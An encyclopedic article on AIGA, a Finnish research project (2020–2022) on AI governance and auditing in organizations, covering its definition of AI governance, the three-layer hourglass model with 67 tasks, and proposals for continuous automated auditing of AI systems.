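# AIGA: the Finnish project on AI governance and auditing in organizations

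## The project and its definition of AI governance

AIGA, short for Artificial Intelligence Governance and Auditing, was a Finnish research project on how organizations can keep control of the AI systems they use. It ran from August 2020 to the end of 2022. Matti Mäntymäki, an associate professor of information systems at the University of Turku, led the project, and universities, technology companies and the Finnish Tax Administration took part. The main funder was Business Finland, the government agency that finances innovation and promotes trade. The project's main products were a definition of AI governance for organizations and the hourglass model. The model has three layers, which show how outside requirements pass through an organization into its AI systems, and it comes with a list of 67 tasks. The World Economic Forum's AI Governance Alliance has the same acronym but is a separate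 body.

The University of Turku published two figures for AIGA's total budget. The project's web page, *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Auditing (AIGA) 2020–2022*, gives about €4.25 million, while the award announcement, *DES Led Consortium Receives Major Research Funding for Artificial Intelligence Governance*, gives about €4.5 million. Teivainen (2020), in *Funding for Turku-based project to foster trust in AI*, written for a news service that belongs to Business Finland, reported that Business Finland had granted the whole €4.5 million. This is probably a mistake, because the university described the sum as a total budget and at least two companies also contributed. University of Helsinki's *The Artificial Intelligence Governance and Auditing* lists just under €300,000 from Business Finland for Helsinki's share of the work, €15,000 from DAIN Studios and €10,000 from Solita.

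The lists of partners differ too, and membership evidently changed over the project's life. Both early versions include the universities of Turku and Helsinki, the Tax Administration, and four technology and consulting firms: DAIN Studios, Siili Solutions, Solita and Talent Base. The project page also lists Aivan Innovations. The announcement instead lists Zefort, a maker of contract-management software, which also announced that it had joined. By April 2022, the list in University of Turku's *Artificial Intelligence Is Deciding for Us* (2022) included Zefort, Loihde Advisory and OP Financial Group, a large Finnish bank and insurer, but not Aivan Innovations or Talent Base.

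The partners shared a practical difficulty. By 2020 governments, international bodies and companies had published many ethical principles for AI. *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced the hourglass model, starts from the mismatch between these many principles and the few organizational processes for carrying them out. The University of Turku describes a Finnish case that illustrates the gap. In 2018 the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal barred a credit company from using an automated method that had refused a man credit in 2015. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish instead of Finnish. A commitment to fairness would not have specified who should compare refusals by sex and language, how often, or who had the authority to stop the system.

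*From Ethical AI Principles to Governed AI* (2021), an interview study by the Turku group, found that organizations deploying AI were already applying ethical principles through four sets of practices, including governance, design and development, and building competence. According to the project, they still lacked a comprehensive framework to connect such practices.

In April 2021 the European Commission also proposed the AI Act, a regulation that places stricter duties on riskier systems. The EU adopted it in 2024. Its main duties concern high-risk systems, such as many used in hiring or credit scoring. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it professionally.

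### The definition, clause by clause

In early 2022, the project tried to define AI governance for organizations. In *Defining organizational AI governance*, Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues (2022) found that some earlier definitions described how societies steer AI, which did not help a company decide what to do. The closest definition, which Schneider and colleagues had written for businesses, covered the rules, practices and processes that keep AI serving a firm's strategy, but largely left out ethics and law. The Turku team built on that definition by adding ethical and legal requirements.

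AIGA defines AI governance as "a system of rules, practices, processes, and technological tools". The system must ensure that an organization's use of AI fits its strategies, objectives and values, complies with the law, and meets whatever principles of ethical AI the organization follows.

"System" means that the parts have to connect. A bias test that nobody reads, or an ethics board that never sees the test results, would be an isolated component. Mäntymäki and colleagues expect some of the benefit to come from combining components, such as bias testing and participatory design, in which the people an AI system affects help to shape it.

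All four kinds of component are ways of keeping behaviour within acceptable bounds. None of the earlier definitions had spelled out the role of technological tools, meaning software that detects bias, explains a model's outputs or manages data.

In this definition, "use" covers all engagement with AI in the organization's operations, from defining and designing the use case to maintaining the system and disposing of it. A company that builds a model and a company that only runs one are both using AI in this sense.

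The last part of the definition sets three tests, strategy, law and ethics, which can conflict. A profitable use of AI may be lawful and still violate a principle that the company has signed. Mäntymäki and colleagues acknowledge this and ask organizations to weigh the trade-offs carefully, but they don't rank the three. Law presumably comes first, since it binds regardless, but organizations get no guidance on choosing between strategy and ethics.

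Another weakness is that the definition refers to principles "followed by the organization", which lets the organization choose its own ethical standard. A firm can therefore meet the definition with weak principles, or automatically with none, while a firm that has adopted demanding principles can fail. Still, an auditor can check a company against its own published commitments far more easily than against "the highest standards of behavior", the goal in a rival definition by Winfield and Jirotka. The Turku team reasonably objected that this goal was too vague to guide anyone.

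### Neighbouring kinds of governance

Large organizations already have systems for corporate, IT and data governance. Mäntymäki and colleagues treat AI governance as part of the first two and as partly overlapping with data governance.

Corporate governance is the outermost layer, made up of the checks and balances through which a company answers to its shareholders and other stakeholders. It also sets the codes of conduct that the other kinds of governance follow. IT governance sits within it and determines who makes decisions about information technology and who is accountable for the outcomes. Since AI systems are IT systems, AI governance is a subset of both. Data governance covers decision rights over data, along with the policies and standards for handling it. It overlaps with AI governance only in part, because it covers the data that goes into and comes out of AI systems but usually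 not the models and algorithms that process it. For example, a lender could keep impeccable records of where its data came from and still run a model that discriminates.

The argument for treating AI separately is that AI systems learn and change in operation, have greater autonomy, and work at scale. On scale, Mäntymäki told the university's magazine that a system can process a million decisions practically as fast as one, so an error spreads in a way that a single loan officer's error does not. Mäntymäki and colleagues allow that IT governance may one day absorb AI governance, and Mäntymäki (2022) wonders in *Defining organizational AI governance*, a short summary for general readers, whether AI governance and data governance will merge. In the meantime, the paper recommends building on existing procedures rather than duplicating them.

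### A hard case: the tool nobody can open

Suppose a mid-sized employer buys software that ranks job applications, and the vendor refuses access to the model. The definition's scope suits this case because running a purchased tool counts as use, so the employer can't treat governance as only the vendor's responsibility. Mäntymäki and colleagues expressly wanted to include smaller organizations that have no influence over how others develop AI.

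The verb "ensure" is a problem because the employer can check only part of how the tool works. It controls the tool's purpose, the terms of the contract, how its staff use the rankings, and whether to stop using the tool. It can also compare the scores of matched applications that differ only in sex or age. But it cannot examine the training data or see which features carry weight, and tests of outputs catch only the patterns that somebody thought to look for. Few buyers would have thought to test for lacrosse, for example, but the University of Turku mentions an American CV-screening system that rated applicants most highly if they were called Jared and played lacrosse.

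Human review is a limited safeguard. According to Mäntymäki, European organizations typically use algorithms for preliminary work and recommendations and leave the final decision to a person, though he would like to know how often that person departs from the recommendation. In hiring, the preliminary work determines much of the outcome, because a person may never read the application of someone the software ranks 400th.

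The definition has a strict and a loose reading. Under the strict reading, an employer that cannot verify how a hiring tool treats applicants does not have governance over it and should not buy it. Under the loose reading, "ensure" means taking reasonable steps, so almost any buyer with a checklist qualifies. The paper does not specify which reading applies. Mika Viljanen, the legal scholar among its four authors, told the university's magazine that many organizations avoid making decisions they cannot fully explain, which suggests that organizations can at least work under the strict reading. He also said that insisting on intelligibility sacrifices performance if an intelligible system detects 90 percent of cases and an unintelligible one detects 98 percent.

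The case also shows a structural gap in the definition, which covers one organization at a time, while the employer's problem lies in its relation with the vendor. The employer most needs information from the vendor, and can get it only through bargaining or law. The AI Act starts from this relation between provider and deployer.

### How settled the concept was

*Defining organizational AI governance*, by Mäntymäki and colleagues, appeared as an opinion paper, and the university's publication register classes it as non-refereed. This is not a flaw in a proposal for how to use a term, but the definition's authority has to come from something other than peer review, such as agreement among researchers or success in practice.

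There is decent evidence that researchers agree very little on what AI governance means. For *AI governance*, a systematic literature review published in 2023, Birkstedt, Minkkinen and colleagues searched three databases and found 1,071 articles published between 2010 and 2021. Screening cut these to 82, following up citations brought the number to 97, and a quality score left 68, of which 45 dated from 2020 or 2021. Few of the articles defined AI governance explicitly, and the definitions the team did find covered different subjects. One concerned how government agencies create value and manage risk, and another how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI.

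Of the 68 studies, 61 were conceptual, four were literature reviews, and three were empirical. Almost all of what the sample offered on governing AI therefore came from reasoning about the task, and very little came from observing organizations attempt it. The selection may exaggerate this a little, since the quality score gave points for citations, which recent fieldwork would not yet have collected, and the search left out medical databases. Either choice is unlikely to explain a ratio of 61 to three. Birkstedt and colleagues sorted the literature into four themes (technology, stakeholders and context, regulation, and processes) and named the limited understanding of implementation as one of its central gaps.

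The review team also proposed a working definition, close to the 2022 one but with two changes. It adds requirements set by stakeholders and drops technological tools, which the earlier paper had presented as an advance. The second change may just be loose drafting, because elsewhere in the review the team still counts tools as part of organizational governance. Three of the review's four authors had also written the 2022 definition, so the wording was still changing within a single research group. The group continued to work on the subject after the project's funding ended. Birkstedt's doctoral dissertation, *Governing artificial intelligence* (2024), again covers the move from ethical principles to organizational practice.

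### A market for responsible AI

Besides better governance, the project's stated purpose was to find out how governance practices could become commercial products and services, and what kind of business ecosystem might grow around them. The University of Turku presented this as an opportunity for Finland, arguing that regulation and public concern would soon create a sizeable European market. Outi Keski-Äijö, who headed Business Finland's AI programme, also expected AIGA to lead in the long run to products and services that reduce the risks of using AI.

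Whether such a market would appear depended heavily on what people expected of it. Minkkinen and Mäntymäki studied those expectations with Markus Philipp Zimmer of Leuphana University in Germany. The University of Turku group features their article in its publication list, *Responsible AI and AI governance*. They first analysed five EU policy documents from 2018 to 2020 and found four expectations: that trust is the foundation of AI, that ethics and competitiveness support each other, that Europe has its own approach based on values, and that Europe will lead the world in responsible AI. They then interviewed 15 developers, researchers and consultants, nine of them in Finland or Germany, for an hour on average. Two members of the research team coded the transcripts independently and compared results.

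The three call what they found "expectation work", deliberate effort to create or negotiate expectations about the future, and they distinguish five types. Some interviewees repeated the EU's view (reproducing). Others derived practical steps from it, such as a professional association for AI auditors (translating), or added new ambitions (extending). Some challenged expectations by questioning whether they made sense (scrutinizing), as when one developer remarked that nobody has a clear answer even to what ethical software is. Others challenged them by pointing to conflicting facts, such as commercial interests taking priority over transparency (rooting).

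One expectation about the market is that ethics will be profitable. A practitioner in AI auditing foresaw a huge market once EU rules became law, because responsibility would then be a matter of compliance, as had happened with privacy. A consultant in Switzerland described companies as defensive and said that one always has to explain the business case to them. Both accounts suggest that demand would come mainly from legal obligation, and little of it from a belief that responsible firms earn more. The study cannot establish this, because it covered only fifteen people, whom the researchers found partly through their own networks, and it recorded what experts expected rather than what anyone bought. Its advice that organizations should join the ecosystem early, for reputation, partnerships and learning, therefore goes well beyond its data.

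The project's closing statement on the subject was more confident. Minkkinen (2023), in *Roadmap to competitive and socially responsible artificial intelligence*, written with the project consortium and published on 16 February 2023, names six drivers:

- the movement from ethical principles to AI governance
- the commercial potential of responsible AI, and its challenges
- standardization
- the automation of AI governance
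- business ecosystems around responsible AI
- pressure from stakeholders

Two of the six are about business outright, and automation is at least a potential product. Company practitioners helped to write the document.

Several of the partners sell advice or software to organizations that use AI, and the project also worked with Saidot, an AI governance company. In April 2022 the researchers described a future, about five years away, in which consulting firms would audit other companies' use of AI. Firms that sell these services gain if customers come to believe that governing AI is necessary, complicated and best done with outside help, so they had an interest in the project's results. A funder whose job is to create Finnish business had a milder interest in them.

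In the definition paper, Mäntymäki and colleagues declared no conflict of interest and named Business Finland's programme as their source of funding. All four worked at the university, and nothing in the record suggests that a company dictated a finding. Some partners also had an incentive to keep procedures from becoming too heavy, because the Tax Administration and OP Financial Group, with which the researchers tested their tools, would have to follow them. The advice to reuse existing governance before adding more also runs against a vendor's interests.

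The partners' commercial interest matters less for a definition, which is easy to adopt and which anyone can criticize without collecting data, than for claims about what organizations should do or buy. A partner could make money from the claims that an organization needs a long list of tasks, that it needs outside auditors, or that responsibility recoups its cost. Those claims therefore need evidence from people who could not profit from them.

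## The hourglass model and its 67 tasks

The hourglass model describes how an organization can achieve the goals set out in AIGA's definition of AI governance. Mäntymäki and colleagues first published the model in 2022 and revised it in February 2023. They drew on research into AI ethics, IT governance and software development, worked with companies that use AI or advise others on it, and checked each element against the Commission's proposed AI Act.

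### Three layers

The environmental layer, at the top of the hourglass, consists of requirements from outside the organization. Law is the most binding, followed by ethical principles and guidelines, and then pressure from stakeholders such as customers and investors. There was little evidence for stakeholder pressure. Mäntymäki and colleagues found no studies of public awareness of AI governance and noted that investors' awareness was still limited.

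In the organizational layer, in the middle, managers decide what the organization wants from AI and provide the staff training and other resources. They also state the organization's values and its risk tolerance, meaning how much legal, reputational or other risk it will accept. AIGA uses "value alignment" to mean keeping the organization's AI systems consistent with its values and risk tolerance. Risk tolerance matters because principles often conflict, for example when a more efficient system needs more personal data, and somebody has to decide how far to compromise one principle for another.

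In the AI system layer, at the bottom, designers and developers apply all this to particular systems. This layer contains the 67 tasks.

Requirements move down through the layers. Managers interpret laws and principles, and developers implement the resulting policies in each system. Some legal requirements, such as keeping documentation, apply to an AI system directly, so the model also has an arrow from the top layer straight to the bottom one. Information moves up, because managers can't oversee a collection of AI systems without reports on them. The organization can also try to influence its stakeholders and the rules.

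The sand in the hourglass represents outside requirements, such as principles and laws, and the neck represents the organization's work of turning them into procedures. According to the model, these requirements do not make AI responsible until an organization has done that work.

The image fits the rest of the model less well. Managers select and reinterpret requirements, so a principle may reach the developers in a weaker form or not at all, whereas sand passes through the neck unchanged. In the model, information and some legal duties also move upward or around the neck, which sand can't do.

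### Eight groups of tasks

| Group | Tasks | Number | What the organization does |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | T1–T16 | 16 | Registers the system, defines its purpose and users, sets performance measures, approves it and monitors it |
| Algorithms | T17–T30 | 14 | Does much the same for each algorithm within the system |
| Data operations | T31–T39 | 9 | Checks its right to use the data, the data's quality, and the assumptions built into it |
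| Risk and impacts | T40–T48 | 9 | Assesses, reduces and tracks harm to people, society and the environment |
| Transparency, explainability and contestability | T49–T53 | 5 | Finds out who needs explanations, provides them, and gives people a way to contest decisions |
| Accountability and ownership | T54–T56 | 3 | Appoints the people responsible |
| Development and operations | T57–T59 | 3 | Sets up workflows and sign-offs, and connects AI governance with its other governance |
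| Compliance | T60–T67 | 8 | Identifies the relevant law and checks the system against it before and during use |

These numbers follow the paper's appendix, because the summary table in the paper itself accidentally omits T13, the decision to approve a system.

Six of the eight groups of tasks repeat roughly the same cycle, in which the organization designs its monitoring, carries it out, and holds regular health checks. A health check is a full review of a system, algorithm or data source, as distinct from day-to-day monitoring. The repetition has also produced some mistakes. In the tasks for monitoring performance, impacts, transparency and compliance, the AI System Owner is supposed to act when "version control processes" reveal a problem. Version control keeps a record of software updates, which is the wrong place to look for a problem such as discrimination. The phrase was presumably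 copied from the task on version control, where it makes sense.

### Stages and roles

The tasks follow a life cycle for AI systems from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The cycle runs from design, data collection and model building through verification and deployment to operation. The appendix lists 40 tasks under headings for design, data and building, 13 under verification, and 14 under operation. Ten of the 53 tasks before operation involve designing the monitoring and health checks used later, so more than the 14 operation tasks deal with systems in use.

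Most of the tasks come early in a system's life for a practical reason. Mäntymäki and colleagues point out that a company can lose its investment if it discovers a legal obstacle after building the system. But an organization that buys a finished system, or has run one for years, is already past the stages where most of the tasks belong. Academic work in general also seems to focus on the early stages. *Implementing AI Governance* (Khan, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2026) compared 48 empirical academic studies with 27 non-academic documents from bodies such as consultancies, standards organizations and AI companies. The academic studies concentrated on the period before deployment, while the other documents gave more attention to monitoring, maintenance and responding to incidents.

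The model divides responsibility among three roles. The Head of AI oversees all the organization's AI, starts new projects, and sets up the common workflows. The AI System Owner is responsible for one system from development to retirement. The Algorithm Owner has the same responsibility for one algorithm, to the extent that the organization has enough access to it. All three need enough knowledge to weigh risks against rewards, and enough authority to act.

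Most of the work falls to the AI System Owner, who handles the system's performance targets, approves it for use, and then makes sure somebody monitors it. Banks and other regulated firms often separate such functions, because people who have spent a long time on a project are poor judges of whether to abandon it. Mäntymäki and colleagues include legal and ethics experts at several points, but only as advisers. The tasks don't require a second person to agree to the approval, or prevent the owner from being a manager whose bonus depends on the launch.

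### A bank's credit-scoring system

Suppose a bank is developing a system to score loan applicants. The bank first enters the system in a register with a unique identifier and the relevant documents (T1). Without this clerical step, the bank could forget it has the system and fail to review it.

The AI System Owner then arranges a preliminary assessment of possible harm to applicants, staff, society and the environment, including effects on equality and the distribution of wealth and power (T40). A credit score can determine who buys a home, so the bank should involve its ethics advisers at this point. The Algorithm Owner checks for bias in the algorithm itself and for patterns it may have found in the data by chance, and assesses how far people can explain its results (T41).

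A fuller assessment of effects on health, safety and fundamental rights (T42) follows only if the preliminary one suggests that the effects will not be negligible. This is easy to judge for credit scoring. In less obvious cases, an owner in a hurry has an incentive to find the effects negligible.

T43 concerns discrimination, and it would have applied to the credit company that the Finnish tribunal stopped in 2018. Finnish law, as Mäntymäki and colleagues summarize it, prohibits treating people less favourably because of characteristics such as their language, even when the cause is an apparently neutral rule. Different treatment is allowed if a law requires it, or if it serves an acceptable aim by proportionate means. Since machine-learning models are often hard to explain, the team suggests testing their outputs on real data. The bank's lawyers would help design a test that compares refusals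 for, say, Finnish and Swedish speakers with similar incomes and debts.

The bank also has to find out who will expect an explanation (T49), such as rejected applicants and loan officers who have to decide whether to trust a score. It then designs the explanations and a way to contest a decision (T50), perhaps a letter giving the main reasons for a refusal and a phone number applicants can call to ask an employee to reconsider. T50 requires only that applicants can contest decisions "in an appropriate manner and to an appropriate degree", so the bank could offer anything from a full rehearing to a web form.

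The bank does legal work alongside these tasks. It surveys the laws that may apply (T60), and its lawyers analyse them in depth once the system's purpose is reasonably clear (T61). Developers consult the lawyers before making design decisions with legal consequences (T62). The bank also plans how it will keep up with changes in the law and review its compliance (T63 and T64). Before the system goes into use, the lawyers assess whether it complies (T65). This is the only task where the appendix uses "must" instead of "should" for a person's duty.

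In the next task, approval (T13), the owner reviews the documentation and decides whether the system's impacts are acceptable and whether it meets its performance targets. The documentation would include the lawyers' assessment, but no rule covers what happens if that assessment is unfavourable, or if the system predicts defaults well but treats one group badly.

Once the system is running, the bank monitors its performance against the measures and alarm thresholds it chose earlier (T15). For example, a model trained on data from years of low interest rates may assess borrowers incorrectly when rates rise. In the health check (T16), the bank reconsiders the system's purpose, users and surroundings, and whether it has been monitoring the right things.

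Under the model, the AI System Owner is responsible for comparing refusals between groups and oversees decisions to deploy and retire the system, which settles two of the questions from the Finnish case. The bank has to decide for itself how often to make the comparison and, probably hardest of all, how large a difference between two groups is too large.

The bank could still use its scoring algorithm if it had bought it from a vendor that kept the workings secret. T27 allows an organization to approve an algorithm it can't inspect, after reviewing the available documents and judging whether using the algorithm would exceed its risk tolerance or break the law. T27 therefore supports the loose reading of "ensure" in AIGA's definition, under which reasonable steps are enough.

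### The value-agnostic objection

Mäntymäki and colleagues describe the framework as "value-agnostic", meaning that it doesn't prioritize any ethical position. Accordingly, 44 of the 67 tasks require the organization to consider its own values or risk tolerance, usually by checking that something fits them. The tasks therefore share the definition's weakness, since a bank that cared about little besides growth could set undemanding targets, meet them, and pass its own health checks.

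The law excludes some of this. Mäntymäki and colleagues assume that organizations use AI legally, and tasks T60 to T66 concern the law rather than the organization's values. T43 also requires the system's outputs to comply with non-discrimination law. A bank that knowingly scored people by their language would not be following the framework, whatever its values were.

But the legal limit is less strict than it looks, because risk tolerance includes regulatory risk. Where the law is unclear, managers can decide to accept that risk. T67, the compliance health check, requires reviewers to assess whether the bank's compliance processes fit its values and risk tolerance, although one would expect them to assess whether the system complies with the law.

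Westerstrand (2025) argues in *Fairness in AI systems development* that AI can be legal and still unethical, because laws come out of political processes rather than exercises in ethics. Westerstrand, who works at the University of Turku's school of economics, compared the AI Act with John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls held that a just society gives everyone equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and allows inequalities only if they most benefit the least advantaged. She found that the Act gives limited support to all of these principles. She also warns that organizations that turn principles into processes, and then keep revising the processes, can lose sight of the ethical reasons behind them. The hourglass model seems vulnerable to this, since a developer can complete many of the tasks by comparing a system with a policy, without asking whether the policy is defensible.

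The impact assessments are a better safeguard. T40 to T42 apply whatever the organization's values are, and T40 goes well beyond what the law usually requires because it includes effects on society at large. T44 then requires a plan to eliminate harm as far as possible and to reduce or manage the rest. This is a substantial requirement, but the final standard is again whether the result is acceptable and fits the organization's values and risk tolerance.

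A careless bank would therefore have to record the harm it expected to cause, but could still cause much of it. The record has some value, because managers could not later claim ignorance, and an auditor or a court might read it. The public probably wouldn't read it, since none of the 67 tasks requires an organization to publish its values or assessments.

So the objection succeeds for harm that is legal. Suppose a country's consumer law allowed a bank to look for borrowers who were likely to pay late and keep paying the fees. The bank could build a scoring system to find them and still complete all 67 tasks. In the framework's defence, built-in values would have made it useful to fewer organizations, and four researchers in Turku had no special authority to choose them. But the team already wanted the framework to help produce systems with certain values: transparency, accountability, fairness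 and non-maleficence. It could have made these conditions for approval in T13 without committing anybody to much ethical theory.

Some firms are careless in practice. One of the four articles in Birkstedt's dissertation covers organizations that provide AI-assisted services in high-risk fields. It distinguishes four typical approaches to AI governance: differentiating, pragmatic, risk-taking and disinterested. The approach depends on seven factors, including regulation, customers' expectations, and the organization's culture and values. A disinterested firm is unlikely to adopt the 67 tasks voluntarily, and a risk-taking firm could adopt them and record a high risk tolerance.

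### Evidence from practice

Mäntymäki and colleagues developed the model with industry partners and tested it with one large Finnish financial company, presumably OP Financial Group. They give no results and don't say which tasks the company tried, how much work the tasks took, or whether any of them changed a decision. The partners' involvement is some evidence that the tasks make sense to practitioners, though some partners had a commercial interest in a long list of tasks. The University of Turku group still lists the paper as a preprint in a publication list that includes work from 2025.

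There is better evidence on how people build AI systems, and therefore on whether the model suits their work. In *AI Governance in the System Development Life Cycle*, Laato, Birkstedt and colleagues (2022) derived 20 governance concepts from interviews with professionals in AI and software development. They placed these in three stages (design, development and operation), some in more than one. This supports AIGA's decision to arrange governance by life cycle. They also concluded that governance requirements vary because every project is different, which is harder to reconcile with a single list for all organizations.

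A companion study, *Integrating Machine Learning with Software Development Lifecycles* (2022), examined the difficulty of fitting machine learning into standard models of software development. Laato, Mäntymäki and colleagues interviewed 19 experts with 5 to 29 years' experience, including developers, professors and start-up directors. They found the interviewees by referral, starting from three academics, and stopped when three interviews in a row had produced nothing significantly new. Each interviewee commented on four models, ranging from waterfall, in which the stages follow one another in a fixed order, to DevOps, in which a team builds, tests, releases and monitors software in a continuous loop.

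Two of the findings pose problems for the hourglass model. First, roles were fluid, and the jobs of data scientist and software engineer were converging. One data scientist described a project in which he obtained the data from clients while a colleague processed it. The bank in the example above would have to decide which of two such people was the Algorithm Owner, and decide again for the next project. Second, the interviewees adapted every development model to the customer and the project. A later article, *Machine Learning System Development in Information Systems Development Praxis* (Laato, Minkkinen and colleagues, 2024), cites earlier research in which as few as six percent of developers followed any particular method rigorously.

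None of these interviews tested the 67 tasks, and governance may be different, because a regulator can punish a bank for skipping a legal check but not for skipping a daily team meeting. Still, organizations will probably choose among the tasks rather than carry out all 67 as written. The framework offers little help with that choice, since it doesn't identify a minimum set. A bank that dropped the discrimination test could repeat the Finnish credit company's mistake, even if it kept the register and the performance monitoring.

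The 2022 interviews also suggest that automation could make the tasks less of a burden. Interviewees generally favoured MLOps, which applies DevOps to machine learning and automates much of the training, testing and monitoring of models. One, who led data projects, wanted to build governance checks into the same automated process. Many of the hourglass tasks would suit this, including version control, data-quality checks and alarm thresholds, though deciding whether a credit score's effects on society are acceptable would not.

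Later work has added little evidence about results. Khan and colleagues, most of whom worked on AIGA, list the hourglass model among the notable proposals for putting AI governance into practice, but they describe implementation as a challenge and report no trial of the model. The closest thing to an outside test comes from Laurea University of Applied Sciences in Finland. In *AI Governance: Achieving EU AI Act Compliance in the Dynamo Project*, Burns, Edelberg and colleagues (2025) considered whether the task list would suit DYNAMO, an EU-funded project that is developing AI tools to protect healthcare, energy and marine transport from cyberattacks. They judged the list an excellent guide, but they based this entirely on documents, and nobody had yet carried out the tasks. They also expected that DYNAMO would have to do most of its governance "on the fly", because some of its algorithms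 did not exist yet and almost all would depend on the situation.

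## Auditing AI systems

In the hourglass model, AI System Owners largely judge their own work, and an audit adds a second opinion. The Turku group's main contribution to the subject was a 2022 proposal that software should do much of the auditing continuously while the AI system is in use.

### What counts as an audit

*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023), a review of the field, treats auditing as one of several governance mechanisms. An auditor follows a fixed procedure to compare the behaviour of a system or an organization with standards set in advance, and is independent of the people who run it. Governance also includes what the auditor examines, such as policies, roles and approvals. Monitoring differs from auditing mainly in who does it and why. The team that runs a system monitors it to find and fix faults, whereas an auditor may use the same figures to judge whether the system meets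 the standard.

AI auditing could repeat the problems of older kinds of audit. Mökander cites the accounting scholar Michael Power's view that financial audits mainly produce comfort, and notes that safety audits can turn into box-ticking that creates a false sense of security. He adds that without shared standards for AI audits, claims that a system has passed one are hard to verify.

*Ethics-based AI auditing* (Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki, 2024) distinguishes internal audits, which use information from inside the organization, from external audits, which usually rely on public information and the model's outputs. Internal auditors may be able to examine the training data, but they have the same employer as the developers, so they are less free to criticize than external auditors, who often have less information. External auditors can still learn a lot from outputs. In an American study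 that Mökander describes, researchers answered job advertisements with invented CVs under white-sounding or black-sounding names. The CVs with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a call back. The same method would work on software that ranks CVs.

Auditors also have to choose between checking a system against principles and checking its effects. The Turku group took its definition of ethics-based auditing from Mökander and others, who describe it as assessing whether behaviour is consistent with ethical principles or norms. Brown and colleagues instead define an ethical audit as an assessment of an algorithm's negative impact on people's rights and interests.

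Suppose an employer promises that a person will review every application its software rejects. An auditor of that promise would check whether the reviews took place, and the employer could pass even if the reviewer confirmed every rejection. An auditor of effects would look at who got interviews, and might find that applicants over 50 almost never did. But that auditor would also need a norm to decide which differences count as harm.

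### Why one audit is not enough

A traditional audit describes a system at one moment. Suppose an auditor tests a CV-ranking tool in January and finds that it scores matched applications from men and women equally. The tool retrains every month on the employer's latest hires, and in spring the employer hires mostly men. By June the tool has learned to favour CVs that mention military service, which in Finland is compulsory only for men, and women's scores have fallen. The employer is still relying on the January report, which accurately describes the model tested then but not the one now in use.

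Minkkinen, Laine and Mäntymäki (2022), in *Continuous Auditing of Artificial Intelligence*, add that AI systems work and change much faster than human auditors work. They concede that many systems use fairly static models with periodic updates. An organization could repeat the audit of such a system after each update. However, these audits would still miss changes in the people the system assesses, for example if an employer that screens CVs with AI began advertising abroad and received CVs unlike any in the training data.

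### Continuous auditing

In continuous auditing, which accounting researchers have discussed since 1989, software checks transactions against set rules as they happen and reports exceptions to an auditor. Minkkinen and colleagues found no established research that applied this to AI, so they combined a 2018 definition from accounting with the definition of ethics-based auditing. They define continuous auditing of AI as a nearly real-time electronic system that supports auditors by continuously and automatically checking whether an AI system is consistent with relevant norms and standards.

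The definition covers only the software. People still choose what it checks and decide what to do about its alerts. Since the software needs constant access to the AI system, Minkkinen and colleagues expected it to suit internal auditors best, at least at first. They also thought providers could use it for the post-market monitoring that the proposed AI Act would require.

Continuous auditing is hard to tell apart from monitoring because both use software to compare live figures with a threshold. The process is an audit only if someone outside the team that runs the system receives the figures and gives an opinion on them.

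The definition of ethics-based auditing mentions principles as well as norms. Minkkinen and colleagues left principles out because someone must turn a principle into a norm or standard before anyone can audit it continuously. For example, a program can check a bank's fairness only after someone has defined a specific test, such as whether refusal rates for Finnish and Swedish speakers with similar incomes and debts differ by more than three percentage points.

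This is sensible, but it leaves the hardest part of the audit to whoever writes the rule. Laine and colleagues cite a count of at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness. Group fairness means that different groups get similar outcomes, and individual fairness means that similar people get similar treatment. If Swedish speakers in some region earn more on average, a lender that treats everyone with the same income alike will refuse a larger share of Finnish speakers, which is fair to individuals but unfair to groups under these definitions. Transparency is also ambiguous. It could mean documents that inform users about the system, as Brand and McElroy (2025) point out, or an explanation of the system's logic.

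An organization that uses a ready-made tool may not notice that somebody has already made these choices. *AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) cites a World Privacy Forum finding that many popular fairness tools apply the four-fifths rule from American employment law. Under this rule, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. A Finnish employer using such a tool would be checking its hiring against an American standard.

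### How existing tools scored

Minkkinen and colleagues also assessed how well existing frameworks and tools would suit continuous auditing. They gave one point for each of six criteria. The last column below shows how many entries in their results table met each criterion.

| Criterion | What earns the point | Entries that met it (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| Real time | It works in real time or nearly so | 15 |
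| Repetition | It repeats the audit regularly | 8 |
| Data collection | It collects and evaluates data | 18 |
| Automation | It audits automatically | 20 |
| Preset criteria | It uses criteria set in advance | 25 |
| Legal requirement | The audit serves to meet a legal requirement | 18 |

Five or six points meant high suitability, three or four medium, and fewer than three low or uncertain. The paper's text lists 35 frameworks and tools, with 7 rated high, 10 medium and 18 low, but its table has 38, with 8 high, 11 medium and 19 low. The text also gives the number of highly rated tools as one but describes two, so the researchers probably added entries late and didn't update every total. On either count, few entries were ready for continuous auditing.

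The scores are only a rough guide. They record which features a publication describes, and Minkkinen and colleagues report no tests of whether the tools detect anything. The six criteria also count equally, although the team concludes that only real time, repetition and automation distinguish continuous auditing from ordinary auditing. Australia's ethics framework for AI therefore scored four points without meeting the criteria for real time or repetition. Another entry with four points looks for security flaws in how websites handle cookies, which has little to do with AI. Only eight entries meet all three distinguishing criteria, and two of them are in the medium group.

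The two highly rated tools are capAI and Fairlearn. capAI, which Luciano Floridi and colleagues at the University of Oxford published in 2022, got all six points. It is a procedure for showing that an AI system conforms to the AI Act as the Commission proposed it. An organization reviews its system at each stage from design to retirement, using an internal review protocol. It also produces a data sheet summarizing the system's purpose, functions and performance, and a scorecard for outsiders on the system's purpose, values, data and governance. People presumably have to do most of this work, so it is unclear why capAI earned the points for real time and automation.

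Fairlearn is open-source software that Bird and colleagues at Microsoft presented in 2020. It has an interactive dashboard for examining unfairness, and algorithms that reduce unfairness while managing the trade-off with the model's performance. It deals with, for example, systems that distribute opportunities unfairly or work less well for some groups. It got five points, missing only the one for legal requirements. Fairlearn could do the calculations in a continuous audit, but an organization would still have to connect it to the live system, choose a measure of fairness and decide who receives the results. Minkkinen and colleagues expect specialized tools like this to be most useful inside a broader framework.

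### Who audits the automatic auditor?

If people distrust an AI system because it is opaque and unpredictable, they may have no better reason to trust the software that audits it. That software would need an audit too, and so would whatever audited it, without end. Minkkinen and colleagues raise this objection themselves and suggest several ways to stop the regress.

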